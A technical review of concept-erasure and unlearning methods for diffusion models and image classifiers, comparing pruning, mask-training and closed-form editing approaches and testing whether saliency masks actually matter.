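Zeroing gave only partial protection against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a small addition to the prompt, brought back the Van Gogh style in 2% of cases after zeroing and 32% after ESD. For nudity, it succeeded 64.8% of the time after zeroing and 76.1% after ESD.

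### Neurons that become active again

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, started from such attacks and asked why fine-tuning fails to stop them. They compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a version that ESD had fine-tuned. In each of 22 layers, they measured how much every neuron's activation had dropped on prompts that name the concept:

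$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z^{*}(c)\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde z(c)\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $z^{*}$ is the neuron's activation map in the original model and $\tilde z$ is its map in the erased one. They called the five neurons with the largest drop in each layer concept neurons. They then measured how much each neuron in the erased model changed when an adversarial prompt $c_{\text{adv}}$ replaced the ordinary one:

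$$\delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde z(c)-\tilde z(c_{\text{adv}})\rVert_1\right]$$

For nudity, Van Gogh and churches, concept neurons changed more than other neurons at every denoising step measured. Heat maps show the same pattern, with concept neurons active in the original model, quiet after ESD, and active again under attack.

This fits the view that fine-tuning hides a concept instead of removing it, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Neither measure adjusts for a neuron's usual activity, so a neuron with large activations will tend to score high on both. And if an attack makes the model draw churches again, neurons that help draw churches almost have to become active, no matter why the attack worked.

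Yang and colleagues zeroed individual weights rather than whole concept neurons, because a neuron can serve several concepts or something as general as color. Zeroing weights can cut some of a neuron's inputs and keep others. They chose this approach after zeroing the top concept neuron in each layer of the ESD model for nudity, which improved erasure but raised COCO FID from 14.32 to 17.31.

### Training the mask in P-ESD

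P-ESD doesn't compute a score first and then cut. It uses ESD's loss to train the mask itself, while every weight keeps its original value:

$$\min_M\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^{*}\odot M}(x_t,c,t)-y\rVert_2^2\right]$$

As in ESD, the target $y$ is the original model's prediction pushed away from the concept. In this formula, a one in $M$ keeps a weight and a zero removes it, which is the reverse of the masks for ConceptPrune.

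Gradient descent can't train a list of ones and zeros directly, so Yang and colleagues give each weight a trainable number $m$ and compute a soft mask from it:

$$M_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m}}$$

Every $m$ starts at 1, where the mask is 0.99995 and the model is practically unchanged. The mask is 0.88 at $m=0.2$, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at −0.2. After 250 training steps, P-ESD rounds the mask, which removes every weight whose $m$ has fallen to zero or below. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an Adam-type optimizer, $m$ needs at least about ten steps in the same direction to fall from 1 to zero. The steep curve keeps most mask values close to zero or one, so the rounding changes little.

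The loss here reflects the combined effect of all the current removals, while SNIP's score considers one weight at a time. But this approach requires backpropagation through the whole model at every step.

The loss doesn't limit the number of removed weights, yet P-ESD removed only about 0.0012% of the weights to erase nudity. For nudity and objects, the mask covers the layers outside cross-attention, and most of the removed weights were in self-attention and feed-forward layers. For styles, it covers only the cross-attention layers, and most of the removed weights were in the value matrices. ESD divides the layers in the same way.

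The erasure is easy to store and undo, because anyone with the original model needs only the mask to switch it on or off. A model released without the mask is harder to restore, although its exact zeros show which weights were pruned.

### P-ESD on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Yang and colleagues tested each model with ordinary prompts and with two attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiff (called UnlearnDiffAtk in the ConceptPrune tests). Both attacks search for tokens to add to the start of the prompt, five for nudity and three for styles and objects. The table gives the share of prompts for which the detector found no nudity. AC (Ablating Concepts) is a fine-tuning method that replaces the target concept with a similar, harmless one. P-AC trains a mask with AC's loss.

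| Prompts | ESD | P-ESD | AC | P-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 95% | 63% | 83% |
| UnlearnDiff | 40% | 86% | 17% | 36% |
| P4D | 39% | 82% | 26% | 42% |

Zeroing neurons makes ESD much more robust to attack but helps AC less. P-AC still failed on most of the UnlearnDiff prompts, so zeroing doesn't make every loss robust. On the full I2P benchmark, the detector counted 19 exposed body parts in P-ESD's images, compared with 122 for ESD and 817 for the original model.

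For Van Gogh's style, P-ESD succeeded on all 50 ordinary prompts, and on 90% and 86% of them under the two attacks. It improved on ESD much less consistently for objects. Across four classes and two attacks, it won six of the eight comparisons and lost two. UCE, which doesn't prune, beat P-ESD in four of the eight.

P-ESD hardly reduced image quality. In the nudity case, COCO FID was 13.60 for P-ESD and 14.32 for ESD, and in the style case it was 15.08 and 15.01. P-ESD's nudity figure is lower than the original model's 14.64, but a better FID doesn't mean that P-ESD changed less. When Yang and colleagues made the sigmoid less steep, FID fell further, to 12.75, but the model withstood 59% of attacks, down from 86%.

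They also combined ESD with magnitude pruning, which zeroes the smallest 10% of the weights, either before or after fine-tuning. Both versions did better than plain ESD on ordinary and adversarial prompts, though not as well as P-ESD. Some of the robustness may therefore come simply from having zeros in the network. But P-ESD's trained mask did better with several thousand times fewer zeros, so their location probably matters too.

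### A stricter contrast in Forget It All

Both methods so far were designed mainly for one concept at a time. ConceptPrune handles several by combining their masks with another OR, so it zeroes every weight selected for any of the concepts. In Chavhan and colleagues' test with multiple objects, ConceptPrune reached a UA of 93%, compared with 96% for UCE. Its COCO FID was slightly better, at 17.5 against 17.7, but its CLIP score was worse, at 29.9 against 31.0. Chavhan and colleagues expected quality to decline with a very large number of objects.

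Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, designed their method for this case. It also zeroes weights in the second feed-forward matrix without any training, but it changes the score, the selection over time and the way the masks combine. (Another approach, in *Sculpting Memory* (2025), combines a dynamic mask with a concept-aware loss.)

The score extends Wanda's. Let $X_j$ be the activations of input $j$ over all positions, and $Y_i$ the output of channel $i$. At each denoising step, the score is

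$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\,\frac{|\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle|}{\lVert X_j\rVert_2\lVert Y_i\rVert_2}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first two factors are Wanda's score. The third is the cosine similarity between input and output, which lowers the score of a connection that carries a strong signal unrelated to what the channel finally produces.

The formula simplifies because $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ cancels, leaving $|\langle W_{ij}X_j,Y_i\rangle|/\lVert Y_i\rVert_2$, the size of the part of the connection's contribution that lies along the channel's output. Without the absolute value, these parts would add up to exactly $\lVert Y_i\rVert_2$, so the score measures how much of the output is due to each connection. With the absolute value, a connection that opposes the output can score as high as one that supports it.

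Contrastive concept saliency then compares a concept prompt, such as "a golf ball on the table", with a base prompt, "a table":

$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the average scores for the two kinds of prompt, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation for the base prompts. Suppose a weight has an average score of 1.0 for the base prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the concept raises the average to 1.2, its saliency is zero. If the concept raises it to 1.5, its saliency is 0.2. ConceptPrune's second condition would accept both increases. Forget It All also ranks weights by the size of the increase, so it would favor a weight like number 2 in the earlier example.

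The margin may not matter much. Deng and colleagues normally used ten samples per concept, but when they erased ten classes using one sample per concept, which leaves no standard deviation to subtract, UA fell from 98.1% to 97.3%. Any improvement over ConceptPrune more likely comes from the ranking by increase or the cosine factor.

### Consistency over time and within a layer

A weight that responds to the concept at only one denoising step can still have a high average. Forget It All therefore adds a term for persistence:

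$$A_{ij}=\frac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_t S_{t,ij}+\frac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{1}\left[S_{t,ij}>\tau_t\right]$$

The first term is the average saliency over $T$ steps. The second is the share of steps at which the weight ranks in roughly the top 5% of its layer, the cutoff set by the threshold $\tau_t$.

A weight with a saliency of 4 at one step out of ten and zero at the others has a higher average than a weight with a steady 0.3 that is always above the threshold (0.4 against 0.3). Once the share of steps above the threshold is included, the first weight gets $(0.4+0.1)/2=0.25$ and the second gets $(0.3+1)/2=0.65$, so the steady weight scores higher. The equal factors don't guarantee equal influence, because the share of steps always lies between 0 and 1, while the saliency depends on the scale of the weights and activations. If typical saliencies are around 0.01, the share of steps determines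 almost the entire score.

Deng and colleagues call the next selection "spatial", referring to positions in the weight matrix rather than in the image. The score has already pooled the image positions. For each output channel, the method lists the $r_2$% of inputs with the highest $A$. It also lists the top $r_2$% in the whole layer, then selects the weights that are on both lists.

Using both lists gave a UA of 98.1% on ten classes, compared with 97.6% for the channel list alone and 97.2% for the layer list alone. This is a little odd, because the overlap of two lists can't contain more weights than either of them. The reason may be that smaller masks have fewer weights in common, so the merging rule, which spares shared weights, spares fewer.

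The method needs no training, but $r_2$ has to be tuned. The recommended value is 0.7% for seven of the Imagenette classes and 3% for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps, which were harder to forget. The only way to tell which concepts are hard to forget is to erase them and check the result.

### Merging the masks

When Deng and colleagues merged the masks with a plain OR, they zeroed some weights that most of the concepts had selected. A weight that responds to golf balls, churches and chain saws alike probably does something general. Forget It All therefore counts the masks in which each weight appears:

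$$s_{ij}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{Mask}^{(c)}_{ij}$$

It zeroes the weight only if $0<s_{ij}<\lceil\alpha C\rceil$, where $C$ is the number of concepts. For objects, $\alpha$ is 0.6, so with ten classes a weight that appears in one to five masks becomes zero, and a weight that appears in six or more stays. Deng and colleagues call such weights "concept-agnostic".

With $\alpha=0.6$, the rule spares well under 1% of the selected weights, yet it raises the COCO CLIP score from 28.32 with a plain OR to 29.46, compared with 31.42 for the original model. UA falls only from 98.4% to 98.1%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.4 spares more weights and raises the CLIP score to 29.78, but UA drops to 94.8%.

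These figures also help explain why Forget It All outperformed ConceptPrune, which reached a UA of 92.7% and a CLIP score of 27.93 on the same ten classes. Forget It All did better on both measures even with a plain OR. Its new scoring and selection account for nearly all the extra erasure, and its merging rule accounts for most of the gain in quality.

The rule assumes that the erased concepts have little in common. If someone wants to erase ten breeds of dog, the weights that draw dogs in general will appear in most of the masks, and the rule will protect them. Painters overlap less, but Deng and colleagues still had to raise $\alpha$ to 0.8 to erase the styles properly. With "naked" and "sexual" as two targets and $\alpha=0.6$, the rule would spare every weight that both masks selected. With a single target, it would spare every selected weight, since $\lceil 0.6\rceil=1$ and each one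 appears in one mask, so an implementation has to skip the rule in that case.

### Results for several concepts at once

Deng and colleagues erased all ten Imagenette classes together, and then only the first five to see how this affected the other five. The five-class averages are recalculated here from the per-class scores because a few of the printed averages don't match them. The largest error makes SalUn look worse by giving its UA as 77.7% instead of 84.7%.

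| Method | Ten erased: UA | Ten erased: COCO CLIP score | Five erased: UA | Five erased: other five recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget It All | 98.1% | 29.56 | 97.9% | 76.4% |
| ConceptPrune | 92.7% | 27.93 | 97.3% | 53.7% |
| UCE | 91.4% | 29.25 | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| SalUn | 76.8% | 29.93 | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| ESD | 61.4% | 30.12 | 73.4% | 72.2% |

Forget It All has the best combination of erasure and preservation. ConceptPrune erased five classes about as well but did much more damage to the others. Its model drew a recognizable gas pump only 22.5% of the time, although gas pumps were not a target. SalUn preserved the other classes best but erased unevenly. When it was used to erase ten classes, the classifier still recognized 92.2% of the images generated for tench, one of the ten.

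The original model's images of the five preserved classes were recognizable about 94% of the time, 18 points more than Forget It All's. The real loss may be smaller, because the tests of preservation and erasure probably differed in some way. Forget-Me-Not, which erases very little, scored lower on each of the five classes when it was supposed to keep them than when it was supposed to erase them.

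For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Forget It All reduced the number of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 743 to 32, compared with 148 for ConceptPrune and 182 for UCE. COCO FID barely changed, at 14.02 against 14.04. The reduction varied by category, and the detector counted seven cases of male genitalia before erasure and eight after.

Forget It All also worked on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023. Its UA on ten classes was 96.8%, compared with 87.4% for UCE. COCO FID rose from 13.4 to 17.8 with Forget It All and to 19.9 with UCE. Computing the masks took about 11 seconds per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of concepts. In a test with up to 50 ImageNet classes, Deng and colleagues judged quality acceptable up to 45 and expect it to worsen as the number reaches the hundreds.

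They give the share of zeroed weights as under 0.3% in the text but about 6% in a table. Both figures can be right if the table counts only the second feed-forward matrices. Those matrices make up about 4% of the model, according to ConceptPrune's figures, so zeroing 6% of their weights would zero about 0.24% of the model's weights.

UA depended heavily on which layer's weights were zeroed. It was 98.1% for the second feed-forward matrix, 93.0% for the first, 61.1% for the cross-attention keys and 26.6% for the cross-attention values. UCE does erase concepts by editing the cross-attention layers, so the lower scores there suggest that deleting a few weights isn't enough and that the remaining ones have to change as well.

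### Solving for new cross-attention weights

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, present SPACE as a sparse version of UCE. UCE uses the fact that cross-attention turns text into keys and values by a simple matrix multiplication. If $c$ is the text encoder's vector for "Van Gogh" and $c^{*}$ is the vector for "art", then it is enough to find a matrix $W$ that treats $c$ as the original matrix $W^o$ treated $c^{*}$. UCE minimizes

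$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\sum_{\text{erase}}\lVert Wc-W^oc^{*}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{\text{keep}}\lVert Wc_j-W^oc_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^o\rVert_F^2$$

The first term redirects the erased concepts, the second protects a list of concepts to keep, and the third keeps all the weights near their original values. The loss is quadratic, so setting its derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

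$$W=W^o\Big(\sum c^{*}c^T+\lambda_1\sum c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(\sum cc^T+\lambda_1\sum c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE needs no images and no backpropagation through the U-Net, but Novello and Tonello found that it hardly erased styles or nudity from SDXL. They attribute this to the number of parameters. UCE spreads tiny changes across all the weights in the key and value matrices, of which there are 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL.

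### How sparsity enters the solution

SPACE adds an L1 penalty to UCE's loss:

$$\min_W\;\mathcal{L}(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so the problem can no longer be solved in one step. SPACE uses FISTA, a standard algorithm for such problems. Each iteration takes a gradient step on $\mathcal{L}$, then shrinks the weights with a soft threshold like SalUn's, but towards zero instead of their original values. A momentum term speeds this up. The problem is convex, so the algorithm approaches the best solution for this loss. The procedure normally takes 1,000 iterations, and "closed-form" refers only to the formula for each update.

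The penalty therefore makes the final matrix sparse, but not the change to it. About 80% to 90% of the key and value weights end up at zero, and most of the others change too.

A weight can become zero without having anything to do with the erased concept. Suppose a weight multiplies an entry that is zero in the vectors of all the listed concepts. The first two terms of the loss then don't depend on it, and with $\lambda_2=1$ it only has to minimize

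$$(w-w^o)^2+\lambda|w|$$

The solution moves $w^o$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$. In the SDXL style experiments $\lambda$ was 0.0225, so the shift is about 0.011. A weight of 0.010 becomes zero, and a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.019. UCE would leave both unchanged. Real text vectors rarely contain exact zeros, but a few concepts constrain only a few of the many directions in text-vector space. So for most weights SPACE probably acts much like magnitude pruning, while the first two terms adjust the weights that remain.

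Novello and Tonello ran two controls. Without the sparsity penalty ($\lambda=0$), SPACE produced nearly the same images as UCE, as expected, since the two methods then minimize the same loss, which has a single minimum. Raising the weight of UCE's erasing term made the images stop matching their prompts, and no intermediate weight gave a good balance between erasure and prompt fidelity. The penalty is therefore responsible for the stronger erasure, but neither control separates the effect of sparsity aimed at a concept from that of sparsity in general. Testing this would require a run with the penalty but without the erasing term.

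### What SPACE saves and what it costs

When Van Gogh is the target, the modified SDXL weights take up 188 MB after SPACE, compared with 630 MB after UCE, because SPACE sets many weights to zero and zeros compress well. SPACE erases a concept in under two minutes, while Ablating Concepts takes 17 minutes on the same hardware. The edited model still needs as much memory as the original to generate images.

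The main measure for styles was the share of images in which CLIP recognized the style. The table shows the results in SDXL when Novello and Tonello erased only Van Gogh.

| Style | Original | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 58% |
| Watercolor | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Hokusai | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 74% |

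SPACE erased more of Van Gogh than UCE did, but it harmed Picasso more than its target and Warhol nearly as much. It's hard to agree with Novello and Tonello that this is the best trade-off between erasure and preservation. When they erased Monet as well, with the same $\lambda$, Picasso stayed at 92%, so the damage to other styles is also hard to predict.

The nudity results are stronger. On 142 I2P prompts about nudity, SDXL produced 61 nude images, UCE 37 and SPACE 16. Novello and Tonello also compared SPACE with Scissorhands in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives an independent measurement of Scissorhands. The figures are shares of nude images, so lower is better.

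| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| UCE | 39.4% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| Scissorhands | 23.9% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| SPACE, medium penalty | 21.1% | 27.7% | 14.1% |
| SPACE, strong penalty | 2.8% | 24.5% | 6.3% |

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of ready-made adversarial prompts. With the medium penalty, SPACE was about as effective as Scissorhands and used no training images. The strong penalty nearly eliminated nudity on I2P but barely helped against Ring-A-Bell.

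A stronger penalty also changes other images more. On Juggernaut-XL, a model based on SDXL, raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the number of nude images from 48 to 19 but raised KID, a measure similar to FID, from 0.004 to 0.011 on prompts without nudity. Stopping early doesn't avoid the damage, because the weights reach their final sparsity fairly soon but the concepts on the list to keep need many more iterations to recover.

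### The four methods side by side

| Method | Data needed | Training needed | Where it acts | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | pairs of prompts with and without the concept | none, only forward passes | second feed-forward matrices | 1–3% of these, about 0.12% of the model |
| P-ESD | the concept's name | 250 steps, for the mask only | cross-attention for styles, other layers for nudity and objects | about 0.001% of the model |
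| Forget It All | pairs of prompts, about ten samples per concept | none, only forward passes | second feed-forward matrices | about 6% of these for ten classes, under 0.3% of the model |
| SPACE | text for the concepts to erase, substitute and keep | none through the U-Net, but about 1,000 iterations of the solver | cross-attention keys and values | 80–90% of these set to zero, most of the rest adjusted |

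## Whether the mask itself makes the difference

To measure what a mask contributes, researchers need to change only the mask. They can remove it, vary how many weights it lets change, or replace it with a random mask of the same size. The random mask is the most important test of weight saliency, because if it works just as well, there was no need to compute saliency scores. Comparing finished methods can't isolate the mask's effect, because the methods also differ in their losses, training data and length of training. For example, Scissorhands kept better image quality than SalUn while letting every weight change, but it also used a different erasing loss.

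### Adding a mask to existing methods

Fan and colleagues ran four unlearning methods with and without their mask on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to forget a random tenth of its training images. One method, influence unlearning, estimates what the weights would have been without those images and changes the weights to match. The gap in the table is the average difference from a retrained model, in percentage points, over the same four measures as the Scissorhands comparison. The retrained model's test accuracy was 94.26%.

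| Method | Gap, no mask | Gap, mask | Test accuracy, no mask | Test accuracy, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | 7.15 | 1.15 | 92.83% | 93.93% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 2.37 | 94.06% | 89.89% |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 93.20% | 88.67% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 | 94.01% | 94.24% |

The mask reduced the gap for every method, but by a large amount only for random labeling. A smaller gap doesn't mean that the model preserved more accuracy. With fine-tuning and influence unlearning, accuracy fell by about four points on both test and retained images, but the gap still shrank because UA and the membership attack score moved much closer to the retrained model's.

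Fine-tuning trains only on the retain set, yet accuracy on that set fell from 99.88% to 96.06% when a mask restricted the updates. This is odd, because freezing weights should make a model change less. The masked version may have used a higher learning rate, since Fan and colleagues searched for learning rates and, in SalUn's case, also for the best update fraction. They give the ranges they searched but not the values they chose. If the learning rates differed, the mask was not the only difference between the two versions.

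For random labeling, the membership attack accounts for 5.74 of the 6 points by which the gap shrank. Without the mask, the attack classified 37.36% of the forgotten images as outside the training data. With the mask, it classified 14.39% that way, compared with 12.88% for the retrained model. The classifier got 7.61% of the forgotten images wrong without the mask and 2.85% with it, while the retrained model got 5.24% wrong. By this measure, the unmasked version forgot slightly too much and the masked version too little, by almost the same amount. A lower learning rate without a mask might have had a similar effect.

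The mask is meant to protect what the model should keep, but these classifiers don't show that benefit:

| Share of images forgotten | Gap, no mask | Gap, mask | Retained images right, no mask | Retained images right, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.15 | 1.15 | 99.67% | 99.62% |
| 20% | 4.65 | 1.11 | 99.60% | 98.61% |
| 30% | 4.70 | 1.76 | 99.36% | 95.91% |
| 40% | 5.54 | 2.78 | 99.61% | 95.01% |
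| 50% | 6.65 | 2.65 | 99.55% | 94.28% |

(The unmasked figures for 50% come from the main results of the SalUn paper. Its ablation table has the accuracies for 10% in that row, apparently by mistake, and so gives a gap of 4.95.)

The masked version lost more accuracy on the retained images as the classifier had to forget more images, while the unmasked version lost hardly any. The choice of settings, rather than the mask, may again be the cause. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the mask barely helped when the forget set was a fifth of the images, reducing the gap from 0.89 to 0.82. The unmasked model's score on the membership attack was already close to the retrained model's.

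Forgetting a whole class is more like erasing a concept. Here the mask reduced the gap from 3.20 to 0.56, and nearly all of the gain came from more complete forgetting. The unmasked version still classified about a tenth of the forgotten class correctly. Accuracy on the retained images barely changed, from 99.92% without the mask to 99.93% with it. But a mask isn't necessary for complete forgetting, since Habbati and colleagues reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero with unmasked random labeling in the same kind of classifier.

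The mask may also make some methods easier to tune. When Fan and colleagues tried a range of settings for influence unlearning, UA varied less with the mask than without it.

### Changing the number of updated weights

The SalUn tests of the update fraction, in which updating 90% of the weights harmed the images and updating 10% left the airplanes in place, come closest to a test of masking in a generator. But Fan and colleagues changed the number of updated weights without adjusting the training, so the total size of the update probably changed too. Suppose the model has $N$ weights, the mask lets a fraction $p$ of them change, and each of these moves by the same amount $d$. The distance between the old and new weights is then

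$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2=d\sqrt{pN}$$

Updating 90% of the weights therefore moves the model $\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$ times as far as updating 10%. The mostly frozen model may have still generated airplanes because it moved too little, and more training might have stopped it from doing so. Smaller steps might have preserved image quality in the model with 90% of its weights updated.

A fraction of one half therefore worked with this training schedule, but that does not show that airplanes depend on about half of the weights. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tune the learning rate for each fraction or stop each run at the same distance from the original model.

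### Random masks in a small diffusion model

Fan and colleagues also replaced the saliency mask with a random one on the same diffusion model. Some images for "airplane" turned into noise, and several other classes lost quality. SalUn's images looked better in both respects, and the researchers take this as evidence that choosing the right weights matters in image generation.

The comparison with a random mask is the best direct evidence that saliency matters in a generator, but it consists only of sample images. The paper reports UA and FID for SalUn, ESD and the retrained model, but not for the random mask. Without those figures, or results from several random masks, we can't tell how large or consistent the difference is.

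The training settings may have made the choice of weights unusually important. The retain-set loss term had a coefficient of only 0.001, compared with 0.5 when they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion. The two loss terms can differ greatly in size, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the retain set's influence. The learning rate was also ten times higher, at $10^{-4}$ over 1,000 steps. If they used Adam, as they did when retraining this model, a weight could have moved by about 0.1. With steps this large and perhaps little correction from the retain set, any protection for the other classes had to come mostly from the frozen weights.

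A random mask selects about the same share of weights in every layer, while a saliency mask selects a larger share in some layers than in others. So the noisy images could come from changing the wrong layers rather than the wrong weights within them. Testing a random mask that selects as many weights in each layer as the saliency mask does would separate these explanations.

### The matched test in a classifier

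Habbati and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, but on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made copies forget one class by random labeling. Some copies used SalUn's mask, some a random mask of the same size, some a mask based on the diagonal Fisher score, and some no mask. All started from the same weights and trained for ten epochs with the same loss, data and learning rate, which came from SalUn's released settings. They repeated this for all ten classes with three random seeds.

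The versions with SalUn's mask, a random mask and no mask all stopped predicting the forgotten class entirely, so further tests measured how much information about the class remained in the classifier. The main test, prototype recovery, averages the activations just before the final layer for five images of the forgotten class. It then checks whether the activations for other images of that class are closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes. The test doesn't change the weights, and a lower score means the class is harder to recover.

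| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the weights by saliency rather than at random made practically no difference to how well the class could be recovered. The saliency mask did 0.6 points better than the random mask (before rounding), while the gap between the saliency mask and retraining was about 52 points.

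A noisy experiment can miss a real effect, so a small measured difference doesn't prove that two methods are equivalent. Habbati and colleagues therefore used two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be −5 points or lower, and the other whether it could be +5 points or higher. If both possibilities are rejected, the true difference is within five points of zero, at the chosen level of confidence. The researchers set the margin at five points because recovery varied by three to four points between seeds. Every comparison between the masks on CIFAR-10 passed, with $p<0.001$.

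The versions also differed in how much gradient they could use. With plain gradient descent, a step lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\sum_i m_i g_i^2$$

A random mask that selects half of the weights keeps half of this sum on average, so each step initially makes about half as much progress as it would without a mask. The results were still nearly identical, so the equivalence doesn't depend on the versions making equal progress per step.

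They also trained a linear probe on the frozen features. On CIFAR-10, its scores with the different masks were within 0.2 points of each other. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that their own probe recovered a forgotten CIFAR-10 class about equally well with and without SalUn's mask. In the newer study, however, the probe recognized 98.0% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. The formal test's five-point margin covers most of that 6.2-point gap, so the small differences between masks are better evidence than the test.

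### Labels that don't look random

Habbati and colleagues also recorded which wrong label each forgotten class received most often. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, that label was the same with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. The researchers attribute this to the geometry of the features, meaning that forgotten images move towards whichever class lies nearby.

A simpler explanation is that the program probably replaced each label with the next one in the dataset's list. On CIFAR-10, airplanes were labeled as automobiles, automobiles as birds, birds as cats, and so on, with trucks at the end of the list labeled as airplanes. On CIFAR-100, apples were labeled as aquarium fish, lions as lizards and tanks as telephones, each the next class in alphabetical order. With the saliency mask, the most common wrong label covered 81% to 96% of the forgotten images in each CIFAR-10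 class. The paper describes drawing labels at random from the nine wrong classes, which shouldn't produce this pattern.

If so, the comparison between masks is still fair, because every version had the same labels. But the agreement on wrong labels is no longer separate evidence that the masks are equivalent. The high recovery on CIFAR-10 may also depend on this choice, since giving every forgotten image the same new label could group them more tightly than scattering them across nine classes would.

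### What CIFAR-100 adds

Prototype recovery is much less informative on CIFAR-100, which has many similar classes. The retrained model scored 25.5%, the same as SalUn and only three points above an untrained network. Results also varied widely between runs. Without a mask, recovery of "maple tree" was 26.7%, 56.8% and 12.8% with the three seeds.

SalUn's saliency mask and the random mask differed by 1.2 points, but the equivalence test was inconclusive ($p=0.08$). The other comparisons among SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask were also inconclusive, and an ordinary test found no significant difference. Habbati and colleagues tested ten classes and estimate that they would need about 40 to settle the question.

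The case for equivalence on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on the linear probe. Its scores differed by at most 0.6 points between the masks and passed the equivalence test with $p<0.001$. But the probe recognized 92.5% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining, a gap barely larger than the five-point margin. The results are good evidence that the masks had similar effects on probe scores, but these scores don't separate good erasure from bad very well.

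They also varied the update fraction from 10% to 70%, using three classes from each dataset. The saliency mask had no consistent advantage at any fraction, although the CIFAR-100 results were again noisy.

### Does the gradient explain it?

Habbati and colleagues think the masks were equivalent because the gradient is concentrated in the late layers. On CIFAR-10, the last two residual blocks and the classification layer accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set before any masking. They argue that most of the update happens in those layers whichever weights a mask selects.

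But the late layers also hold about 94% of the weights. The last block has about three quarters of all the weights, the block before it about 19%, and the classification layer less than 0.1%. The late layers account for about 92% of the squared gradient, so the average squared gradient per weight is no larger there than elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, they account for only about 81%, so the average is clearly higher in the early layers.

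The gradient of the random-labeling loss, which drives the updates, is more concentrated, with about 99% of it in the late layers on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. Even so, a simpler reason for the similar results is that a random half and a salient half of this network both consist mostly of late-layer weights.

To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the classification layer and trained only the remaining 24.8% of the weights. The classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, though on CIFAR-100 this typically took two or three epochs instead of one. They conclude that forgetting doesn't require late-layer updates, which contradicts part of their explanation.

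The location of the updates did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100:

| Version | Prototype recovery | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers only | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Retrained | 25.4% | 87.4% |

Recovery was 33.5 points higher with early-layer updates than with late-layer updates, and fairly close to the original model's 67.9%. The choice of weights can therefore matter a lot when it determines which layers change, even if the choice within a layer has little effect. The two versions also updated different fractions of the weights, which may have contributed to the gap. The probe scores were about equal, however, so the late-layer updates moved the forgotten class within the feature space without making it much harder to separate from the other classes.

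### How much two masks have in common

If a saliency mask selects the weights responsible for one class, a mask for another class should select different ones. Habbati and colleagues compared masks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights both masks select divided by the number at least one selects, so identical masks score 1.

Two unrelated masks still overlap by chance. If each selects a fraction $r$ of the $N$ weights, they share about $r^2N$ of them and together cover $2rN-r^2N$. The expected index is

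$$J_0=\frac{r^2N}{2rN-r^2N}=\frac{r}{2-r}$$

For masks that select half of the weights, this is $0.5/1.5=1/3$. The measured average for two CIFAR-10 classes was 0.397. The specificity index expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{0.397-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx0.10$$

If two masks are the same size, a Jaccard index of $J$ means that a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of each mask's weights is also in the other. An index of 0.397 therefore means that two classes share about 57% of their selected weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

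The index is 0 when masks for different classes have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, so a value of 0.10 means that the masks are mostly different. Habbati and colleagues interpret the low index as a sign that the masks overlap heavily and are not specific to their classes, which is therefore doubtful. The masks could differ because each one reflects its class or because the gradients are noisy. Computing two masks for the same class from separate sets of images would help to distinguish these explanations. If those two overlapped much more than masks for different classes do, the masks would contain real information about the class.

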